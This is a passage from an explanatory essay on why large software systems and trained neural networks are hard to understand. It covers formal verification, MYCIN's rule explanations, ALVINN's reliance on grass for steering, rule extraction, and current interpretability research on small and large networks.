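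These aids make it possible to change systems that nobody fully understands. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has more than 30 million lines of code, and its developers release a new version about every ten weeks, typically with over 10,000 changes. Weizenbaum was therefore wrong to think that large systems become impossible to change, but he was right about systems whose owners neglect these records. The Eurozine essay describes Scotland's largest telescope, which is over fifty years old and depends heavily on a retired computer scientist who taught himself its layers of modifications. Its written documentation is scattered in fragments.

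Engineers can also check a system without understanding all of it. Aircraft manufacturers have separate teams write their own versions of a plane's control software, and run these versions on partly different hardware. If two of three versions agree, they overrule the third. A single mistake is unlikely to affect all the versions in the same way, though it could if every team worked from the same faulty requirements.

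### Proof instead of reading

Engineers can also formally verify software, as Intel did with its circuits. They state a property, such as "this program never reads memory that doesn't belong to it", in a precise mathematical language and write a proof that the program has this property for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker then checks each step.

Formal verification was long too expensive for most software. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight to one for CompCert, a verified C compiler.

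AI has changed how much work it takes to prove software correct. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is an ideal job for a language model, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. He would much rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

Ten months later, this had worked on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running small test programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). According to EconoTimes'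 *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs and establish that each will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

The guarantee holds for every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The proofs also apply to the compiled code, so a mistake or hidden alteration by the compiler could not invalidate them. The original seL4 proof covered only the C source code and assumed that the compiler was correct.

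However, the two achievements are not equivalent. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification describes, whereas Claude proved that certain programs don't crash, which is a much weaker property. The new proofs also have several limits:

- They cover only what the test programs do, so a function in a library that no test program calls could still be faulty.
- They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most laptops and phones use other kinds of processor, which need different compiled code.
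- They don't establish that a library gives the right answers.

Minsky's square-root program illustrates the last limit. Someone could prove that it finishes without crashing for every number from 1 to 100, even though it prints the wrong result every time. Programmers call this a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, because they break unwritten rules about how the software should behave. The researchers tried four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

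To rule out logic bugs by proof, someone would first have to write down the unwritten rules, and might get them wrong. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg (1980) also objected that verification deals with programs and not with the larger system, which includes the people who decide what problem the computer should solve. A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't help if the specification describes the wrong problem.

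A proof doesn't necessarily help anyone understand the program, either. Claude's proofs total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 for each test program, and nobody is likely to read them. Engineers can be sure that a program won't crash without knowing how it works. That assurance is enough for many purposes, but it won't help an engineer who has to add a feature.

### When AI writes the code

Weizenbaum thought it took years for a program to lose the people who understood it, but a program written by AI may never have been understood by anyone. The programmer who asked for it may have read it closely, skimmed it or only checked that it ran. Researchers have begun to measure how much such programmers understand.

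In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a randomised experiment with 52 mostly junior software developers, who wrote code with Trio, a Python library they had not used before. Half of them could use an AI assistant that could write the code for them. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used. Developers with the assistant scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill they would most need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

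Developers who had the assistant do most of the work generally scored below 40%, while those who asked conceptual questions or asked for explanations scored 65% or more. But the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested in understanding the library.

Yunhan Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied a more common task, adding features to an existing program. Eighteen graduate students in computer science did this with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot they worked faster and their code passed more tests, but they understood the existing program no better or worse. The researchers also found no correlation between how well the students understood the program and how well they did the task. An experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it suggests that passing tests is weak evidence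 that a programmer understands the code.

Both experiments used short tasks and assistants that worked alongside a person. Neither tested professionals maintaining a large program that AI agents wrote over several months, which would be much closer to the situation Weizenbaum described. Those professionals could at least read the names and comments, run a debugger, or ask an AI to explain a function and then check the explanation against the code.

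## What changed when programs were learned from data instead of written?

A program learned from data consists mainly of numerical weights, unlike code, which consists of instructions a person can read even when an AI wrote it. Some earlier AI systems could list the rules behind each answer. One of the best known was MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s to help doctors identify the bacteria causing a serious infection and choose antibiotics.

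### A program that could cite its rules

MYCIN's medical knowledge was a collection of if-then rules that its builders had obtained from experts. For example, under Rule 009, if a bacterium was round and "gram-negative" (one of the two results of a standard staining test), the program identified it as *Neisseria* with a certainty of 0.8 out of 1.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program explained itself. Its builders made every rule from a set of 60 building blocks and gave each block an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence. During a consultation, it also recorded every goal it pursued, every rule it tried and why any rule failed.

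In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program displayed Rule 037. It had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, such an organism probably belonged to a particular family of bacteria if the infection came from outside the hospital. When the doctor typed WHY again, the program showed Rule 003, which would use the family to identify the organism. The doctor could also type HOW to see where a fact came from. MYCIN cited Rule 027 for the oxygen result. For the gram stain result, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

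These explanations were faithful, because MYCIN took them from a record of the rules it had used. But they could not explain why a rule was true. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out that MYCIN's rules depended on a deeper knowledge of disease that they left out. For example, one rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, but it didn't include the reason, which is that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. When researchers reused MYCIN to teach medical students, they were surprised at how little its explanations helped.

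### How gradient descent sets the weights

MYCIN's approach requires someone who can state the rules and decide how much each one should count. The Eurozine essay describes how its writer did this in 2008 for a program that ignored spammers on Twitter. An account gained a point for each "yes" to questions such as whether more than 17 of its last 20 tweets contained a link, or whether its description contained a word like "free". It lost a point for each "no", and three points marked it as a spammer. With machine learning, a programmer can keep the same questions and let a computer work out how much each answer should count.

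The usual way to do this is gradient descent. Suppose a program calculates a spam score from two clues:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ is 1 if most of the account's tweets contain links, x₂ is 1 if its description contains "free", and each is 0 otherwise. People have labelled some accounts, using 1 for spam and 0 for honest. The weights start at 0.2 and 0.3, and the first account is a spammer with x₁ and x₂ both equal to 1.

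1. **Calculate the output.** The score is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, but the label is 1.
2. **Measure the error.** A common loss function is (score − label)², which gives 0.25.
3. **Find the slope for each weight.** The slope is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. In this case it is 2 × (score − label) × x, or −1 for both weights, so increasing either one would reduce the loss.
4. **Take a small step.** The program multiplies each slope by a small number called the learning rate, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight. The weights become 0.3 and 0.4.
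5. **Repeat with another example.** For the first account, the score is now 0.7 and the loss has fallen to 0.09.

The gradient is the full list of slopes. In a network with several layers, a weight near the input affects the output only through the neurons after it. Backpropagation therefore starts at the output and works backwards, multiplying the effects along each path and adding up the products.

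Both weights in the example rose by the same amount because both clues were present, although "free" may have been there by coincidence. If honest accounts in the training data also use the word, training on them will lower its weight. If none do, the weight will stay high. The loss depends only on the scores and the labels, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring the two closer together, whether or not the resulting method is sensible or readable by a person.

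### Steering by the grass

Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, used this kind of training to teach a computer to drive. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) introduced a small neural network that turned images of a road into a steering direction. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes later versions that learned from about four minutes of a person's driving. Each had 960 inputs, one for each point in a coarse camera image, and typically had four neurons in the middle and 30 output neurons representing different steering directions.

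One of these networks learned from two miles of divided highway and then steered a van for about four miles. When the van came to a bridge, it swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over.

Pomerleau looked for the reason in the weights. For each of the four middle neurons, he drew the weights from the camera as a picture, with light squares for positive weights and dark squares for negative ones. Many of the large weights were in the upper corners, away from most of the road. In the training images, the upper left corner contained a dark triangle of grass beside the highway. The triangle grew as the van drifted left, so its size was a good guide to how far to steer right. On the bridge, a concrete barrier replaced the grass. In test images with a guardrail in the same place, the network's average steering error more than doubled. (Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black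 Box of AI?* gives a slightly different account, in which Pomerleau found the problem by testing the network's responses to many images.)

More training drives might not have helped, because grass was a reliable guide along most of the road and bridges were rare. Pomerleau explained that a network could achieve a lower total error by using the grass, even if it made large mistakes on the few images without it. Gradient descent would therefore push the network towards relying on grass even if the training data included a bridge.

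Pomerleau changed the training data because there was no faulty line of code to correct. He first added random speckle to the images, a standard technique, but this made the steering worse because it hid the thin lane markings and left the large patch of grass visible. He then had his program add a patch of uniform brightness or alter an existing one, usually near the upper corners, three out of every four times it presented an image. The correct steering direction stayed the same. With these patches, the network learned to steer mainly by the line on the left of the lane. It crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles, a record at the time, before a change in the road's width disrupted its steering.

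Pomerleau concluded that neural networks "are not just black boxes", and he had good evidence for his own network. But that network had only about 4,000 weights, nearly all of which connected directly to the camera image, so he could display them as four pictures.

### Two methods with the same answers

Along most of the highway, grass and lane markings led to similar steering, so no one could tell from a record of good driving which of them the network was using. The same problem can arise in networks small enough to work out by hand. Here are two that compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. In both, relu(z) means max(0, z), as in the earlier example of a single neuron.

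Network A = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Network B = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

The table shows the activations of each network's two neurons, followed by its output.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A's neurons | A's output | B's neurons | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
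| (2, 0) | 2, 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |

Both networks give the correct output for all four pairs of 0s and 1s, but they use different methods. Network A adds the two inputs. Its output rises to 1 as the total reaches 1, then falls back to 0 when the total reaches 2. Network B instead calculates how far apart the two inputs are.

On the input (2, 0), A gives 0 and B gives 2. A gives the same output for (2, 0) and (1, 1), because both add up to 2 and produce the same activations. The networks also disagree on some inputs between 0 and 1, such as (0.5, 0.5), where A gives 1 and B gives 0.

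If someone trained a network on only the four original examples, gradient descent could reach either method. Both have a loss of zero, so every slope is zero and training would stop at either one. Which one it reached would depend on details such as the network's starting weights. Neither answer to (2, 0) is wrong, because "exclusive or" is not defined for 2. But anyone who wanted to know how different two numbers are would need B, and they could not tell from a perfect score on the four examples whether they had it.

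### Trying to get the rules back

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, researchers tried to turn trained networks back into rules like MYCIN's. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes the standard approach, which treated each neuron separately, as either on or off. A program searched for every combination of inputs whose weights were large enough to turn the neuron on, and wrote each combination as a rule.

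The number of combinations doubles with each additional input. A neuron with 10 inputs has 1,024, and one of Pomerleau's middle neurons, with 960 inputs, has about 10²⁸⁹. Programs therefore had to limit the search, so they missed some of the rules.

Towell and Shavlik reduced the problem by grouping inputs with similar weights, which let them write rules such as "if three of these four conditions are true, then A". On two problems in molecular biology, their rules were nearly as accurate as the networks. However, they had built these networks from hand-written rules, so most of the neurons already had names. They assumed that training would not change what the neurons stood for, which seemed to be true in the networks they examined.

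Other researchers wanted a method for networks that had not started out as rules. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun trained a network with five middle neurons to model a robot arm, including whether given joint angles would make it hit the table. His program extracted rules that it could prove were true of the network. Under one rule, the arm was safe whenever two of its joints were below certain angles, regardless of the angles of the other three. This rule alone covered 17% of all positions.

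About 11 rules covered half of the positions, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions was curved, and each rule could describe only a box with straight sides, so no finite number of rules could cover every position. Thrun wrote that neural networks "are their own best description", and doubted that anyone would find a way to turn every network into a short and accurate set of rules.

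In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik approximated neural networks without looking inside them. Their program, TREPAN, fed inputs to a network, recorded the outputs and built a decision tree (a flow chart of questions) that gave similar answers. They limited each tree to 15 questions. On four problems, including heart disease and voting in Congress, the trees agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of test cases.

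Craven and Shavlik argued that TREPAN would scale well, and they were partly right, because it can query a network of any size. But their largest networks had 40 middle neurons, and the inputs were already meaningful facts, such as a patient's test results. A tree that tests the brightness of individual points in a photograph would be much harder to understand. A tree built from outputs alone also shares the limitation of the "exclusive or" examples, since it can match a network's answers without using the network's method.

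Craven and Shavlik (1999) acknowledged in *Rule Extraction* that after almost a decade of research, the field had had less impact than it should have. They still thought it could become useful if researchers paid attention to neglected problems.

### Accuracy comes first

Meanwhile, engineers had strong incentives to make predictions more accurate, whether or not anyone could understand them. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, with no credit for simplicity. The system's typical error was about 0.95 stars on a one-to-five scale, so a winning entry had to reduce it to about 0.86.

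The team won the Netflix Grand Prize in 2009 by blending the predictions of many models. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) reports that the final solution included all the predictors from the team's entry of the year before, along with new ones. In the Eurozine essay, Chris Volinsky, a member of the team, says that it combined more than 800 models and that there was "no way to comprehend that fully". The team had published its methods, so a specialist could study them one at a time, but it was much harder to understand how hundreds of predictions combined to produce one customer's predicted rating for one film.

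In 2012 a team led by Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a photograph classification competition with a deep neural network trained on 1.2 million labelled images. The network's five best guesses included the right object about 85% of the time, compared with about 74% for the runner-up. Competing programs mostly relied on features that people had designed, such as detectors for edges in particular directions, and used machine learning only for the last step. The Toronto network learned its own features as well, so no person had written a description of even its intermediate steps.

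### Data as source code

In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, called code that people write "Software 1.0" and programs learned from data "Software 2.0". In Software 2.0, people supply examples and a rough outline of a network, and a computer searches for weights that work. Karpathy compared the examples and the outline to source code, training to compiling, and the finished network to the compiled program.

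He thought this would spread because it is often much easier to collect examples of what a program should do than to write the program. Neural networks also have practical advantages over ordinary code. A typical one performs the same amount of arithmetic for every input, so its running time is predictable and it can't get stuck in an endless loop. When it makes mistakes in unusual cases, programmers add more labelled examples of those cases, much as Pomerleau had done with his artificial patches.

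The comparison with compiling is misleading in one important way, because source code specifies what to do with inputs its author never tried, while a set of examples leaves this open. If two correct compilers translate the same square-root program, both versions should calculate the same root for any number, apart from small rounding differences. Networks A and B both get the same four examples right, but they disagree on (2, 0).

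Karpathy acknowledged that the resulting networks work well but "it's very hard to tell how". He expected many fields to face a choice between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. The gap was smaller on Craven and Shavlik's four problems, where the extracted trees were only one to three percentage points less accurate than the networks. But those problems involved short lists of facts, while Karpathy's strongest examples were images and speech, for which nobody had written equally good rules.

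Karpathy later added a third stage, Software 3.0, in a talk summarised in *Karpathy* (Trencseni, 2025). He described it as instructions to language models, with the English prompt as the source code. Anyone can read a prompt, but the program that responds to it is still a network learned from data.

### From six weights to a trillion

Networks A and B have six weights each, and A also has one added constant. In 2017 Karpathy wrote that typical networks might have millions of weights. Among later language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion, and Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download, has about a trillion. The table shows how long it would take to look at each weight for one second.

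| Network | Year | Weights | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A or B | – | 6 | 6 seconds |
| Pomerleau's driving network | 1992 | about 4,000 | about an hour |
| Toronto image network | 2012 | 60 million | 2 years |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 5,500 years |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | about 1 trillion | 32,000 years |

The training data have also grown, so reading the "source code" is no longer a practical alternative. Pomerleau knew the two miles of highway his network had learned from and could remember that there was grass beside them. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens of text. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need almost 90,000 years to read them and look for similar details.

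## Why does access to every weight not explain what a network does?

A person who spent 32,000 years looking at every weight in Kimi K2 still could not say how it chooses its next word. People have blamed this on several properties of neural networks, including their size, their nonlinear arithmetic and the way training sets their weights. In 2024 the philosopher Anders Søgaard examined whether any of five such properties is enough on its own to make a model opaque.

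### Five possible causes

Søgaard distinguished two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how the training data led to its weights. These correspond to two ways a doctor can justify a diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on an X-ray that looks like a tumour or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms who turned out to have cancer.

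Søgaard's test starts with a model most people consider transparent, such as a small decision tree, and adds one property. If the model becomes opaque, that property is enough to cause opacity. Removing properties from a neural network would be a worse test, because a network with two causes of opacity would still be opaque after losing one. The table gives his results.

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
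|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Works with quantities instead of yes-or-no facts | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Output is not always proportional to input | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Middle neurons have no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training adjusts the weights a few examples at a time | No | Yes |

Nonlinearity sounds forbidding, but simple tax systems are nonlinear too, because income below a threshold is tax-free. Søgaard's example is a chain of two rules:

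1. If x is above 30, replace it with 3x + 4. Otherwise leave it alone.
2. If the result is above 15, multiply it by 4 and add 3. Otherwise leave it alone.

With a little work, anyone can see that inputs up to 15 stay the same, inputs between 15 and 30 become 4x + 3, and larger inputs become 12x + 19. A chain of a thousand rules would be baffling, but Søgaard attributes that to its length.

He gives a similar answer to the complaint that middle neurons don't stand for anything. Physicists multiply volume by density and call the result mass, and a middle neuron that combines two inputs is no more complicated. But this example is simpler than real networks, because one neuron represents mass and nothing else. In real networks, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and many neurons may together represent one property. Suppose one neuron's activation is a patient's height plus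 their age, and another's is height minus age. Neither number means much alone, but half their sum is the height. This combination is easy to find with two neurons, but with thousands, nobody knows in advance which combinations to try. Spreading information over many neurons therefore makes a network's size a much bigger obstacle to explaining it.

The order of the training examples can affect even a model with two weights, and engineers don't usually record it. Incrementality is therefore enough to cause training-opacity, unless the training method is guaranteed to reach the same result in any order. But incrementality does not make the finished model harder to understand. A network's random starting weights could, by a very unlikely coincidence, be identical to those of a trained network, and the two networks would be equally easy or hard to understand.

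A network's weights alone would be equally hard to read whether a person or a computer had chosen them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that researchers typically don't know how their models perform a task because nobody designed those models. A designer could have supplied names, comments and a specification along with the weights, which training does not produce.

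In Søgaard's analysis, only size was enough to make a model inference-opaque. A reader can follow a program that classifies a film review as positive because eight favourable words outweigh four unfavourable ones, but can't keep track of thousands of words on each side, even though the program only adds. Søgaard proposed, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque.

### How small is small?

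*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, offers a way to check this hypothesis. One family of these networks reads a list of numbers, one at a time, and outputs the position of the second-largest. ARC's demanding standard for understanding a network is to work out its accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as one could estimate it by running the network on random examples and counting the mistakes.

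They managed this for a network with 10 weights, which takes two numbers and is meant to pick the smaller. Its weights divide all possible pairs of numbers into six regions. In each region, the network multiplies both numbers by positive constants and compares the results. In four regions, these constants always lead to the right answer. In the other two, the constants should be equal, but they differ by roughly one part in 2,000. The network therefore makes a mistake only when the two numbers are almost the same. The predicted error rate is about one in 13,000 pairs, which closely matches the measured rate.

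The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so ARC needed shortcuts for a network with 32 weights, which it "more-or-less" understands. ARC does not fully understand the next network it studied closely, which has 16 neurons and 432 weights and reads ten numbers. It found that some neurons track the largest number so far, while others track what the largest would be if one entry were missing. This method makes sense because if leaving out an entry lowers the maximum, that entry was the largest, and the new maximum is the second-largest.

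The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that was 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to neurons in their own, and 11 remained largely unexplained.

At one second each, a person could look at all 432 weights in about seven minutes. Either Søgaard's hypothesis is wrong, or a network with 432 weights is too big to count as small. Size seems to matter more when the parts interact. A decision tree with 432 questions would be tedious, but anyone could follow one path through it. In ARC's network, 256 of the weights connect the 16 neurons to one another, and the network reuses them for every number in the list. However, ARC's standard is much stricter than Søgaard's, under which experts only need to be able to say why the network generally gives the outputs it does.

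### Watching every step of training

Engineers could make training less opaque by recording the order of the examples and every change to every weight. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that these records would not be enough to understand how a network's weights develop during training. They call this lack of understanding "learning opacity" and say it affects even people who can watch the whole process.

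One example is grokking, in which a network improves on unseen problems long after it has learned its training problems. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI trained a small network on half of the possible problems in modular division, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and kept the rest for testing. Within about a thousand training steps, it got nearly all the training problems right but did little better than guessing on the others. Many engineers would have concluded that it had memorised the answers and stopped training. But after hundreds of thousands more steps, its accuracy on the unseen problems rose to almost 100%. The researchers could have saved every weight at every step and still not learned why this happened.

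Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity to three features that training shares with complex natural systems such as the weather:

- **Sensitivity to the starting weights.** In one experiment they cite, changing the range of the random starting weights changed the error on test images by up to 12 percentage points. In another, a network learned with one range and failed to learn with a different one.
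- **Feedback.** The slope for each weight depends on all the other weights, so every adjustment affects the adjustments that follow. Researchers struggle to find a usable formula for where the weights of a realistic network will end up, and mostly have to run the training and see.
- **Sensitivity to the data.** In one case, a change to a single training image, too slight for a person to see, reversed the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

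Someone can know a rule exactly and still be unable to foresee its results, even in a system much simpler than a neural network. One such rule replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.53, while 0.52 gives about 0.996.

These features make it hard to predict individual weights, but researchers may still find a simpler description of what the weights do together, as physicists did for gases. Stein and Raidl suggest looking for such descriptions. They also conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible because a learning process without these features would be a very different one, but that doesn't quite follow if a simpler description may exist.

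In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network that had grokked modular addition produced its answers, and found that it used trigonometry. They could then measure how much of each answer came from the trigonometric method at every stage of training. The method had developed gradually while accuracy on unseen problems was still poor, and accuracy then rose suddenly when the network lost its memorised answers. The researchers could learn much more from the record of the weights once they knew what to look for.

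### A complete wiring diagram

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much someone can learn from complete data without knowing what to look for. They studied the 6502 processor, versions of which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. A simulation based on those connections could run real games and record the state of every transistor and wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

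Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the chip and analysed it as if it were a brain, with the transistors as neurons and the games as behaviours. They already knew that a good explanation would describe how the processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the unit that adds numbers.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether each game still drew its first frame.

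| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

A transistor does a simple job, such as helping to add two numbers, and a game may fail without it only because the game needs that job while starting up. The failures therefore don't show that any of the 186 were "*Donkey Kong* transistors". The rules of *Donkey Kong* were in the program that the processor read from memory, not in the processor itself.

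Other standard methods also found patterns that said little about how the chip works:

- **Wiring.** A program sorted some of the transistors into types by their connections. A few types matched real roles, such as storing values, but physically the chip has only one type of transistor.
- **Responses to the picture.** Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel had a particular brightness, much as some neurons respond to particular sights. Jonas and Kording present five of these, none of which was directly related to the pixel's brightness.
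- **Correlations.** Most pairs of transistors seemed almost unrelated, yet a model that treated them all as independent failed badly.
- **Rhythms.** Average activity in different regions of the chip rose and fell in rhythms like those of a brain. These were by-products of the computation.
- **Influence between regions.** A statistical method tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction.
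- **Shared patterns.** Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal for reading or writing memory. They could identify these because they had a list of 25 known signals for comparison.

The data were complete, but the methods did not supply concepts such as "register", "instruction" and "adder". Jonas and Kording point out that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. Better experiments would also have helped. Their recordings covered only the start-up of three games. Having the chip repeat one addition would have made it much easier to tell which transistors were involved.

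The 6502 is an imperfect comparison for neural networks. A small team designed the chip with separate parts for separate jobs, while a trained network may have no such neat divisions, which would make it harder to understand. But researchers can give a network any input, change any activation by any amount and see how the output changes. They can also invent methods specifically for networks, whereas Jonas and Kording deliberately used methods that neuroscientists already applied to brains.

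Researchers who study networks also lack a known correct explanation to check their findings against. They can test their methods on small networks they already understand, but *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) warns that this may favour methods that find only the simple mechanisms people expect. A method would be more convincing if it uncovered a mechanism nobody had thought of and further experiments confirmed it.

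### Is there anything mysterious about a network?

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject the idea that nobody knows how neural networks work. They consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to extend "mysterianism", the view that people can't understand the human mind, to machines that people built.

Guest and colleagues argue that engineers know a network's structure because they designed it, and also know what the network is for and which function it is trained to approximate. A single neuron does much the same calculation as logistic regression, a familiar statistical formula, so they ask why hundreds or thousands of neurons should be any more mysterious. They think the part people don't understand is the data stored in the network. They add that every computational system, from a pendulum to a database, sometimes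 behaves in ways people can't predict or control, yet experts understand those systems. They think the word "understanding" has no technical meaning in claims that people don't understand neural networks, and that it serves to sell AI by making it seem mysterious.

Much of this is right. Every step of a network's arithmetic is ordinary, and people not knowing how a network works is not evidence that it has a mind. Companies can benefit from making their products sound mysterious. People also use "understanding" loosely, which is why ARC had to define the word before it could say whether it understood 432 weights.

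But someone can know a network's arithmetic and its purpose without knowing its algorithm. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which someone can understand a system: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. Guest and colleagues are right that engineers know the problem and the parts, but most researchers who call networks opaque are talking about the algorithm. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that describing a model as matrix multiplication, the bulk arithmetic it performs, can settle questions about what causes its behaviour.

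*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines a mechanism as something that performs its function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Engineers know what each neuron calculates and have a complete list of the connections. But they usually don't know which neurons work together on which step, just as the wiring diagram of the 6502 processor did not label the adder.

Understanding one neuron is not enough, because neurons can do things together that none can do alone. Computing "exclusive or", for example, takes two neurons of the kind in Networks A and B.

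Networks trained on the same task can also learn different methods. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes research on networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic used to work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. Some networks used what the researchers called the Clock algorithm, which treats each number as an angle on a dial and adds the angles. Others used the less intuitive Pizza algorithm or something more complicated.

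The Pizza algorithm relies on the point halfway between two numbers on the dial. For 10 and 3, that point is on the line through the centre from 12.30 to 6.30. The points halfway between 12 and 1 and between 6 and 7 are on the same line, and all three pairs add up to 1 o'clock. The line therefore gives the answer, except when the two numbers are opposite each other, because the halfway point is then the centre. The researchers knew the task and could inspect all the arithmetic, but they still had to investigate each network to find out which method it used.

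### Will networks remain opaque?

Some of a network's opacity is permanent. If nobody recorded the order of its training examples, for instance, that information may be lost. Better tools are also unlikely to produce an explanation that is both complete and short. Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a half-page summary has to leave out more than a full-page one. Researchers can sometimes remove 95% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but that would still leave 50,000 weights in a network that began with a million.

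But a person with a specific question may not need a complete explanation. Pomerleau did not have to account for every weight to find out that his driving network used the grass to steer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are optimistic about interpreting networks because they think networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. The modular arithmetic networks support this view, but they are tiny and do only one thing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still describes interpreting networks with billions of weights as an unsolved problem.

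Researchers have a great advantage over neuroscientists because they can print out every step of a network's computation and repeat it exactly. Søgaard argues that this makes networks less opaque than people. Jonas and Kording had the same advantage with the 6502 microprocessor, and they thought neuroscientists could understand such a chip, but not with the methods neuroscientists were using. Electrical engineers already had the right concepts for that chip, but researchers still have to find out which concepts apply to most of what large networks do, and some of it may have no short description.

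## How much of a language model can researchers now explain?

Researchers can now describe what many parts of a language model respond to, and they can trace some of its answers step by step. They can't yet explain most answers this way, or reliably predict from the parts how a model will behave on an unfamiliar prompt. They also disagree about which parts to study. Many turned away from single neurons as the unit to study in about 2023, but several groups returned to them in 2026.

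The difficulty of interpreting single neurons became famous through InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The best-known example, as Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Nobody could tell from this neuron's activation alone whether a photograph showed a cat or a car. The computation was also hard to follow any further, because the neuron's connections to later neurons seemed to serve both purposes.

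### More features than neurons

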